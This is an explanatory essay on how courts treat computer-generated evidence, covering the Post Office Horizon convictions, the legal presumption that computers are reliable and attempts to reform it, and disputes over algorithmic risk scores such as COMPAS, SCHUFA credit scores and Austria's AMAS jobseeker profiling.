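Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which reached branches from 1999. Staff entered every stamp they sold and every pension they paid out, and Horizon worked out how much cash the branch ought to hold:

expected cash = opening cash + cash taken in − cash paid out

The sub-postmaster then counted the notes and coins. If the total was below the expected figure, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office usually demanded that she pay the difference.

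An honest sub-postmaster could therefore face a shortfall whenever Horizon overstated what had come in or failed to record something that had gone out. In 2015 a sub-postmistress from Dalmellington, in Scotland, was recording the arrival of £8,000 at a branch. The screen did not move on when she pressed a key, so she pressed it again, and Horizon entered the same money four times. Its records now showed £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Four identical entries are fairly easy to notice, but a sub-postmaster may be unable to explain a shortfall caused by a fault that changes one entry among thousands.

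A shortfall occurs when the cash in the drawer is less than the computer's total. It shows that money has gone or that the total is wrong, but not which. Post Office investigators tended to assume the total was correct and look for the explanation in the conduct of the person who had counted the cash. Some sub-postmasters, unable to find the error or pay the money, signed accounts stating that the cash was there. This made it easier for investigators to blame them, and exposed them to a charge of false accounting even if the missing money had never existed.

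To show that the total was wrong, a sub-postmaster needed the full transaction log, Fujitsu's records of known faults, and a record of any changes Fujitsu's staff had made to her branch's data. The Post Office and Fujitsu held all of these. She could print reports in the branch, but they came from Horizon and would contain the same errors.

In *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* (Post Office Scandal), the journalist Nick Wallis describes a case that shows how hard this was. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly phoned the Post Office for help with his shortfalls. In 2007 the High Court ordered him to repay about £26,000, relying partly on the accounts he had signed. He had represented himself, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

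Seema Misra had a lawyer and a computer expert when she stood trial for theft in 2010. Her defence repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data and argued that the trial would be unfair without it, but the case went ahead. A few days before the trial, Fujitsu sent the Post Office a note about a fault in the newer version of Horizon. The fault could not have caused her losses, which predated that version, but the note would have helped her question the assurance that Horizon was sound. The Post Office did not disclose it. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

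### Section 69 and its repeal

English law once required the party relying on a computer to show that it worked. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* sets out the test in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. To use a statement in a computer-produced document, a party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use had made the statement inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been "operating properly" at all material times or, if it had not, that the fault did not affect the document.

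This test was often easy to pass. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the tills at Marks & Spencer, although she was not a computer expert. The test could also create disputes over harmless faults. In 1997 the Lords had to decide whether a drink-driving prosecution should fail because the clock in the breath-test machine was wrong.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office had argued for repeal in its response to the Commission, according to Solicitors Journal. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, and did not replace it. Courts returned to an old common-law presumption that mechanical instruments are in working order, which judges had applied to such things as traffic lights.

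The barrister Paul Marshall calls the Commission's advice a "colossal" error. In his view it rested on two false beliefs: that the operator can see most computer errors, and that most of them come from what the operator typed. If both were true, a defendant who had used the computer every day would be well placed to point out what had gone wrong. The sub-postmistress at Dalmellington could see the repeated entries, but branches had no sign of other faults in Horizon.

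In principle, the presumption does not change the prosecution's burden of proof. A defendant need only present some evidence that the computer malfunctioned, and the prosecution must then show that it was reliable. But she needs information about the system to produce that evidence. A judge may refuse her request for the system's records as speculative unless she can say what fault she expects to find, and she cannot identify the fault without the records.

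It is hard to say how many convictions the presumption caused. Wallis writes that, as far as he knows, nobody cited it in a case against a sub-postmaster. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. The presumption may have influenced those pleas by shaping what lawyers thought they could contest, but nobody can measure that effect.

Keeping section 69 might not have protected the sub-postmasters. Courts had let a store detective vouch for a till, so the Post Office could probably have found somebody to vouch for Horizon. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, which also contained errors. Courts convicted sub-postmasters in cases involving Capture in the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force. In November 2026 a third such conviction went to the Court of Appeal, according to a headline on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

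### What the High Court found inside Horizon

The evidence about Horizon came out when 555 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), the High Court's Horizon Issues judgment, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. The original version, which branches used until 2010, was not robust. Its replacement was somewhat better but still had a significant number of faults, and only a later version, introduced in 2017, was much more reliable. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bugs and the years in which branches experienced them.

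He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete data in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. In the original version of Horizon, an entry made remotely could look as if someone in the branch had made it. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible. The finding cast doubt on the transaction logs as well as the totals, because even a complete log could not prove that the sub-postmaster had made every entry.

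Fraser could reach these conclusions because he had evidence that the criminal courts had lacked. Two experts had studied Fujitsu's internal fault reports, and a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, described how he and his colleagues had dealt with problems in branches. A sub-postmaster charged with stealing £20,000 could not have paid for such an inquiry alone. The Post Office settled the case for £58 million, and most of the money went on legal fees, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*.

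In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, all in cases where the prosecution had depended on Horizon's figures. The court held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the system's problems, so the defendants could not have had fair trials. It also held that these prosecutions were an affront to the conscience of the court. It let the other three convictions stand because it found that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those prosecutions.

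The judges in *Hamilton* thought the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof. It had treated any shortfall Horizon showed as a real loss and left the accused to prove otherwise, while withholding the material that might have let them do so. Each conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable. A track record, which Goldman considers the best kind of evidence, was worthless here because the courts had taken the supposedly right answers from Horizon itself.

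Overturning the remaining convictions one at a time would have taken years, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. It quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, without a court examining each one. Scotland passed its own Act. Ministers accepted that some people who had stolen might also be cleared. They were in much the same position as the Massachusetts court that could not tell which drivers had received wrong breath-test readings.

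The Westminster Act did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). The department had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters and had still not finished reviewing those cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### The public inquiry's figures

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of his public inquiry's final report in July 2025. He found that British courts had convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, a total that covers all prosecutors. Another 50 to 60 people stood accused but escaped conviction. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* lists further findings from the report:

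- 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it
- there was a "real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides
- about 10,000 people were eligible to claim compensation
- the government had paid out more than £1 billion by June 2025.

Williams concluded that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon was capable of error. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. Williams left the question of individual blame to a later volume.

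The police are investigating possible crimes by those who ran or defended the prosecutions. By May 2026 they had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution. They hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reported that a lack of money had put that date in doubt. At the end of November, headlines on NewsNow gave the number of suspects at the centre of the investigation as 15.

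### Routine messages and disputed totals

The case for keeping a presumption is that courts could hardly work without one. In Hansard's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*, Kidron, a campaigner for reform, quotes a minister who told the Lords in 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. A fraud trial may involve thousands of emails, and a rape trial may depend on text messages. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone and server had worked, trials would take longer, usually without anyone learning anything. Most such evidence is sound, and it is often easy to check, since the same message should appear on the recipient's phone.

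Kidron answered that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it should not remain above the law. Any large program contains mistakes that its makers have not found, and some appear only in rare conditions. A reader of Wallis's post described a mainframe system that misdated records by a century, but only when staff processed them on a 29 February that fell on a working day. The programmers did not properly identify the fault until 1996, over a decade after writing the software. Solicitors Journal mentions revelations in August 2025 that the courts service in England and Wales had covered up a bug in its own software that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

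A system can also be right almost all the time and still be a poor basis for prosecutions, because errors can be far more common among the accounts that lead to prosecution than among all accounts. Suppose that 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and that the software gets one account in every 10,000 wrong. Of the 120,000 accounts, 12 will be wrong. Suppose that all 12 show a large false shortfall and that theft causes another 30 large shortfalls. A prosecutor who looks only at large shortfalls will see 42 cases, and the software will have caused 12 of them, or 29 percent.

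Suppose next that the court clears anyone who can prove a fault:

| | Innocent people who can prove the fault | Cases left unexplained | Innocent people among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company keeps its records to itself | 1 of 12 | 41 | 11 (27%) |
| The company opens its records | 11 of 12 | 31 | 1 (3%) |

These figures are invented, but they show why the absence of a proven fault can be weak evidence that the software worked. A defendant's failure to prove a fault lowers the chance that the software was to blame from 29 to 3 percent if the company's records are open, but only to 27 percent if the company keeps them to itself. A court should infer little from a defendant's failure to explain an error unless she had a fair chance to find the cause.

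The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It correctly notes that changing the presumption cannot stop a party from misleading a court, but the presumption affects how much a party gains by staying silent. When the court presumes that a disputed system is reliable, the prosecution can win without producing anything about the system's faults, which it would risk losing by withholding if it had to show reliability. The department acknowledges that a change could put more onus on whoever supplies the evidence.

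### Attempts at reform

Kidron and Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time supporter of the sub-postmasters, have tried to change the law through several bills. An amendment that they backed in late 2024, which Wallis reproduces, would have made electronic evidence admissible in any of three situations:

- nobody challenges the evidence or the reliability of the system behind it
- the court is satisfied that nobody could reasonably challenge the system's reliability
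- the court is satisfied that the evidence comes from a reliable system.

The judge could consider the system's security, how its operator monitored and fixed errors, and whether an independent body had audited it. This would address most of the concern about delay, because the court would require proof of reliability for a disputed Horizon total but not for a text message that both sides accept.

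However, the amendment relied on other rules for access to records. An expert witness who commented on Wallis's post warned that a company can resist disclosure by arguing that records are irrelevant, confidential or too expensive to produce, and that defendants on legal aid may struggle to find an expert able to frame a request. He compared Horizon with EncroChat, an encrypted telephone network that French and Dutch police hacked. British prosecutors used its messages in drug cases, although France refused to disclose exactly how the police had obtained them. Those defendants attract less sympathy than sub-postmasters but have the same difficulty challenging the evidence.

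Governments of both parties have resisted changing the presumption. In April 2024, while Labour was in opposition, one of its peers put her name to Kidron's earlier amendment. By December she was the minister responding to its successor (Hansard, 2024). In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which closed that April. The ministry asked how to define computer evidence, and whether the law should separate ordinary digital material, such as text messages, from evidence that software itself generates.

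In one reply, PROBabLE Futures, a team of academic researchers, argued that neither the old law nor the present one suits newer systems. It pointed to facial recognition, risk prediction and AI-written witness statements, whose outputs are uncertain even when nothing has broken. A facial recognition program can work as intended and still identify the wrong person. Under section 69, evidence that the program was "operating properly" would not have shown how often it makes that mistake, because measuring the error rate requires validation.

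In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, arguing that a lone defendant cannot look inside a corporation's black box. She withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, hinted at a compromise, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). By the time she brought back a revised version in March, the discussion had moved to changing the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts manage their cases. Peers welcomed the offer but noted that it would leave the presumption in place. Kidron called it a "quick fix", and another peer asked for matching changes to the civil rules, according to Hansard. The civil rules matter because the Post Office ruined Castleton through a civil case, without charging him with a crime.

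GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that another minister, Lord Stockwood, later spoke of bringing the issue to a "logical conclusion". Kidron had asked in March how someone could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system. New rules could give such a person a real chance if they required the party relying on a disputed figure to disclose the system's known faults and its record of changes. They would also need to let the judge exclude the figure if that party refused. Without that sanction, a duty to disclose would have done little against the Post Office, which already had such a duty and ignored it.

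## Risk scores said only to inform a decision, in Wisconsin, Germany and Austria

An investigation could show that a Horizon total was wrong, because the money had either gone missing or it had not. A risk score estimates what a person will do in future, so nobody can check it against the facts when an official reads it. Courts in Wisconsin, Luxembourg and Vienna have used different tests to judge the claim that such scores only inform a human's decision.

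### What COMPAS told the judge about Eric Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with an assessment from COMPAS, software that the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff plan supervision and treatment. COMPAS used his criminal file and an interview to rate his risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of reoffending violently, each on a scale of one to ten. All three ratings were high.

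The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision. Yet the background report included a warning that risk scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.

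In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He could not verify it because Northpointe treated the way COMPAS weighs its factors as a trade secret. He also objected that the score compared him with a group, so his sentence was not individual, and that it took his gender into account.

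The court answered the first complaint by pointing to the 21 questions and answers in the report. Loomis could check whether he had twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, and he could argue from other evidence that the score was too high. The judge had seen no more than Loomis had. But checking the answers could not show Loomis how much twelve arrests had added to his score. Northpointe has published the factors in its violence scale, which include current age, age at first arrest and past violence, but not their weights.

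Secrecy can also hide simple mistakes. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker (2020) found people in Florida records who had long criminal histories and surprisingly low COMPAS scores. Outsiders could not tell whether staff had entered wrong answers or the formula had produced those scores from correct ones.

Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court did not settle this. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored gender would misjudge both, and concluded that COMPAS's use of gender "promotes accuracy". This reasoning is sound in general, but it does not show that COMPAS adjusts for gender correctly.

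### A factor that may count but may not decide

The court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to go on considering COMPAS. They may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be "the determinative factor" in the decision about supervision. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any background report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and give five warnings:

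- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or calculates scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring as populations change.
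- COMPAS was meant for the corrections department's decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who keeps a low-risk offender out of prison because of a score has used the score to determine whether he goes to prison. The court may have meant that scores should only help defendants, but then a defendant with a high score loses the help that others get. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, told ProPublica that, all else being equal, a high score will make a minimum sentence or release much less likely, regardless of the ruling.

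A judge can meet the requirement of independent support and still give a longer sentence because of the score. Loomis faced up to seventeen and a half years, and the same record could have supported many sentences within that range. A score can move a judge from three years to six even when the other factors are enough to justify six. To find out whether it did, one has to know what the judge would have done without the score. Loomis's judge said later that the sentence "would have been exactly the same". The higher court accepted this and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight", but nobody could check his answer, which he gave at a hearing on whether his own sentence should stand.

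Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to say that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. She used dictionary definitions, in which relying on something means depending on it and considering it means observing or weighing it. But a judge who gives a score any weight depends on it to that extent, and there is no reason to show him the score if he gives it none.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the main opinion but thought that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". At the hearing, the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had refused it without explanation. Abrahamson thought the court could have accepted the brief and taken the company's financial interest into account when reading it. She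 would also have required sentencing judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any risk tool they consider. That would give an appeals court something to review, but trial judges would have to assess the tools alone, when the state's highest court had said in a footnote to the main opinion that it was "not in a position to evaluate" the research it cited.

### What a judge needs in order to weigh a score

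A judge can give a score roughly the right weight without knowing how the software calculated it. People can believe Goldman's astronomer because the astronomer predicts eclipses correctly, and a judge could trust a risk tool for the same reason. But the judge would need to know how often the tool has been right about people like the defendant, and Wisconsin had no such figures for its own population. The required warnings disclose that gap but do not help the judge allow for it. A judge who reads that "some studies" have raised questions cannot tell whether to discount a rating of eight slightly or ignore it.

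The judge also needs to know how much the score adds to what she has already learned. Suppose COMPAS gives a high-risk rating to 70 percent of people who go on to reoffend and 30 percent of those who do not. If she knew nothing else about a defendant, a high rating would multiply the odds of reoffending by 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3. But someone with twelve arrests and five returns to custody will almost certainly get a high rating. If 95 percent of reoffenders with such a record get one, along with 90 percent of non-reoffenders with the same record, the rating multiplies the odds by only 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06.

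In an invented example, a judge who puts the chance of reoffending at 60 percent after reading the record should raise it to 61 percent on seeing the score, but would raise it to 78 percent if she mistook the score for separate evidence. The judge in Loomis's case risked making this mistake. He listed Loomis's history, record under supervision and risk assessment as separate grounds, and later explained that COMPAS had "reinforced" his own view. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores come largely from criminal history, so COMPAS may mostly have repeated what the judge already knew.

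Researchers could measure the overlap without seeing the secret weights, by testing how well the scores separate people with similar records. But nobody had given the judge the results of such a test, so the trade secret was not the only obstacle.

Wisconsin's corrections department told its staff to expect to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the software does not account for. A judge can follow that advice if she knows what those circumstances are. Otherwise she cannot tell whether a fact already counts in the score, which is the problem Bell describes.

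### What "high risk" means for one person

COMPAS ratings are ranks. A rating of eight out of ten means that a person scored higher than about 70 percent of a comparison group, not that the person has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. How likely the person is to reoffend depends on how common reoffending is.

In a group of 1,000 people, with the same error rates as before, the software would rate as high risk 70 percent of those who will reoffend and 30 percent of those who will not.

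| | If 10% reoffend | If 40% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend and got a high rating | 70 of 100 | 280 of 400 |
| People who don't reoffend but got a high rating | 270 of 900 | 180 of 600 |
| Chance that someone with a high rating reoffends | 21% | 61% |
| Chance that anyone else reoffends | 4.5% | 22% |

In the first column, nearly four out of five people with a high rating will not reoffend, though they are still between four and five times as likely to reoffend as everyone else. A judge who hears only "high risk" cannot tell which column applies. Violent crime is rarer than crime in general, so the same rating on the violence scale usually means a lower chance of the predicted offence. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin quotes the corrections department's warning that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will score medium or high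 for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence.

The first column also shows why a single accuracy figure can mislead. The software classifies 700 of 1,000 people correctly. Someone who declared everybody low risk would classify 900 correctly but identify none of the 100 who reoffend.

### The dispute over COMPAS's accuracy

The studies before the court conflicted. A 2007 review for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study in 2010 found that the general scale reached 0.70, which it treated as the conventional standard, but that the violence scale fell short. Such a figure is usually the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

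Abrahamson, who paid more attention to the research than anyone else on the court, cited a New York study as finding "71% accuracy". She may have misread it. The figure's size suggests that it also measured how well COMPAS ranked people by risk. If so, it did not mean that COMPAS was right about 71 people in 100.

In May 2016, weeks before the ruling, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants not arrested again within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores meant the same for both groups. Of those with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again.

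Both sets of figures were right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, explained how they fit together. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, V the share of those with a high score who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The share of people who don't reoffend but get a high score anyway is then:

[p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) ÷ V] × (1 − m)

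In Broward County, p was about 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and m was 28 and 48 percent. The formula gives about 44 percent and 23 percent, close to what the journalists found. If p differs between two groups, a score with the same V for both cannot also have the same rates of both kinds of error, unless everyone with a high score reoffends. Someone therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters most, even with better data on reoffending. Such data might change p, because the current figures count arrests and police do not arrest people equally often for the same conduct.

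Later research raised doubts about what the secret formula added. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that COMPAS was right about 65 percent of the time in the Florida data. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well, as did groups of untrained people who read short descriptions of the defendants. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the comparison and got a similar result when participants learned after each case whether they had been right. But algorithms did better than people under more realistic conditions, without this feedback and with reoffending less common. Judges rarely hear how their predictions turned out, so the second study supports using some formula, but not a secret one.

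*Algorithms in Judges' Hands* (Utsav Bahl and colleagues, 2024) found that Broward County judges' use of COMPAS lowered the rate of confinement in every demographic group but widened the differences between racial groups. All these figures come from versions of COMPAS that Northpointe, now called equivant, may since have changed.

### People whose outcomes nobody sees

These studies all lack data on whether people sent to prison would have reoffended on probation. Their behavior after release may differ, because they are older by then and prison may have changed them. Researchers therefore learn about risk in the community mainly from people whom judges were willing to release.

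Suppose that 1,000 defendants have high scores, and judges jail 600 of them and release 400. If the police later arrest 120 of the 400, the arrest rate among those released is 30 percent. If the judges had released all 1,000, the rate could have been anywhere from 12 percent, if none of the other 600 were arrested, to 72 percent, if all of them were. If the judges jailed people almost at random, 30 percent is a good estimate for the whole group. If they had good reasons that the file does not record, such as a threat that a defendant made in court, the rate for the whole group would be higher.

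New York's validation study, for example, covered people on probation, but Loomis's judge had ruled out probation. Even an excellent result in that study would have been uncertain evidence about defendants like him.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly got around the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City. Courts there assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more defendants than others. The behavior of the additional defendants released by lenient judges shows how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released. The method doesn't work for defendants whom every judge would jail.

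### When the score is itself the decision

A few years after Loomis, a German court asked a similar question about credit. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sends it to lenders. A lender refused credit to a woman known as OQ after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and kept the weights secret. Her case depended on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

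SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision and, according to the National Law Review, attributed any harm to the independent choice of whoever used the score. This is the claim that a score is merely a tool, made here by the company that supplies it. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract.

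The court worried that the law would have a gap if only the lender counted as making the decision. OQ would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA knew but would have no duty to explain it to her. The ruling places that duty on SCHUFA.

The CJEU's test also depends on how often people act on a score rather than on what someone was thinking. The court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", a passage that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* treats as central. Refusals can be counted, but nobody can observe what the judge in Loomis would have done without COMPAS. Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less obvious that a score counts as a decision at all, and noted how much the reasoning depended on the German court's description of lenders.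 Oddly, the same calculation could be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when a more independent bank does, and SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with.

The GDPR would not have covered Loomis even in Europe, because a separate directive deals with criminal justice there. But someone could have asked the CJEU's question about Wisconsin's courts by comparing the sentences of defendants with similar records whose scores fell just above and just below the cutoff for "high". A large difference would show that judges were drawing on the rating, whatever reasons they gave.

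In 2025 the CJEU decided how much explanation a person in OQ's position should get. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

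That kind of answer would have been useful to Loomis. If he had learned, for example, that eight arrests instead of twelve would have lowered his rating from nine to six, he could have shown the judge how much of the score repeated his record. Nobody outside Northpointe saw the weights in Wisconsin, but the CJEU requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

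The right to an explanation, and the authority's duty to give one, are clearest when a decision is automated within the meaning of Article 22. If an authority shows that its officials really do make the decision, the prohibition on automated decisions does not apply, and this duty to explain the score those officials read may not apply either.

### Austria's score for jobseekers

A long dispute over Austria's public employment service, the AMS, was about whether officials really decide. From 2016 the AMS developed a system called AMAS to estimate a jobseeker's chances of finding work. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, AMAS used ten kinds of data, including age group, gender, health, care duties and previous career. It left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing. It put each jobseeker in a group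 with high, medium or low prospects, and the adviser was to discuss this grouping with the jobseeker before choosing a plan of support.

According to the trade publication PPC Land, people in the low-prospects group could still get 90 to 95 percent of the support measures, but not expensive specialised training. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Doris Allhutter and colleagues, 2020) analyses the part of the model that its developers had published. A person had high prospects if the model gave them at least a 66 percent chance of 90 days' work within seven months, and low prospects if it gave them less than a 25 percent chance of 180 days' work within two years. In one version of the model, being a woman reduced the odds of finding work by about 13 percent, and being 50 or older halved them.

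Publishing the weights let critics see this, which secrecy like Northpointe's would have prevented. It did not settle whether the service should act on the forecast. Employers may be less willing to hire a woman of 55, and a correct prediction of this could be a reason to give her less training or more. Acting on the forecasts could also help make them true. If people with low prospects get no expensive training and stay unemployed, the data don't show how they would have done with it, a gap like the one in the data on Wisconsin's prisoners.

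In August 2020, before the AMS could make AMAS compulsory for its advisers, Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless it had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers. But it argued that they did not bind the service, and that advisers with little time for each client might simply adopt the system's result. That December the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions with no human involvement, and that whether advisers followed the guidelines in practice was a separate matter.

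The Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled that judgment on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, and the lower court had to reconsider the case. An employers' newsletter, IOE's *Austria*, reported that the higher court had found AMAS to be automated decision-making. That seems to overstate the ruling, since the lower court was then able to reach the opposite conclusion.

The court ruled on 1 September 2025. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), a note by an EU agency, the court found AMAS lawful because advisers kept full authority to decide and could override the result. PPC Land gives more of the reasoning. Advisers had to interview the jobseeker before assessing her prospects, and their training covered what the algorithm left out. They could read an explanation of each classification and ask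 a colleague to check one that looked implausible. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and each office tracked how often they made them. The court concluded that the advisers' role was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature".

These safeguards go well beyond Wisconsin's written warnings, and an adviser who had them all would be much better placed to disagree with a score than Loomis's judge was. But they show only what advisers could do, whereas the SCHUFA ruling depended on what lenders actually did. The Austrian court wrote that there were "no indications" that advisers would treat AMAS as decisive, although the authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt such recommendations, which researchers have since tested in experiments. The AMS had run AMAS only as a pilot. Data on how often advisers in the pilot changed a classification, and whether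 their changes turned out to be right, would have been better evidence than the guidelines.

It may be too late to collect that evidence. Eurofound reads the ruling as support for continued use of AMAS, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had to delete all the system's data and that the project is "definitively dead". The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, so the authority could file only an extraordinary one.

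### Whether using an algorithm delegates power

The Austrian authority also argued that AMAS created new information about people, an "informational added value", and that an agency needs explicit permission from parliament to do that. In its first judgment, the Federal Administrative Court disagreed. It reasoned that the AMS was already allowed to assess jobseekers from the same data, and that anyone who makes an assessment gives some facts more weight than others.

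Cary Coglianese and David Lehr (2017) defend a similar position for American agencies in *Regulating by Robot*. Under American law, Congress can delegate decisions to an agency if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Delegation to private parties is more legally suspect because they may use public power for their own ends. Coglianese and Lehr argue that algorithms raise neither problem. An algorithm's goal must be stated mathematically before it can run, which makes the goal more precise than most statutes. An algorithm also has no interests of its own. Officials choose the goal and the data and decide what to do with the result. On this view, an agency gives away no more power by using an algorithm than by using any other measuring instrument.

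The case for using risk scores is stronger because the alternative is often a hunch. The Wisconsin court noted that judges and corrections staff had long decided matters such as the length of supervision by intuition or habit, without any tested facts. Nobody can inspect a hunch either, but a score at least produces a record that researchers can test.

The argument is strongest when an agency itself chooses what to predict and which scores count as "high". In Wisconsin, a company made many of these choices for a different purpose, and the courts adopted them. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that agencies often adopt such choices when they buy software, without the expert deliberation and public comment that policy-making normally requires.

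Cofone and Strandburg would use error rates as a warning sign that an algorithm's owner or an agency is serving its own interests, because an agency can publish these rates without exposing trade secrets or helping anyone cheat. If the errors fall mostly on one group, or mostly in one direction, they would presume that more disclosure is due unless the agency or company can show otherwise.

The comparison with instruments has a weakness, because a label such as "high risk", "low prospects" or VioGén's "Low" combines an estimate with a limit. An air pollution monitor reports a concentration, and the law sets the limit separately. Giving officials the probability and setting the limit in a public rule would make the score more like the monitor's reading.

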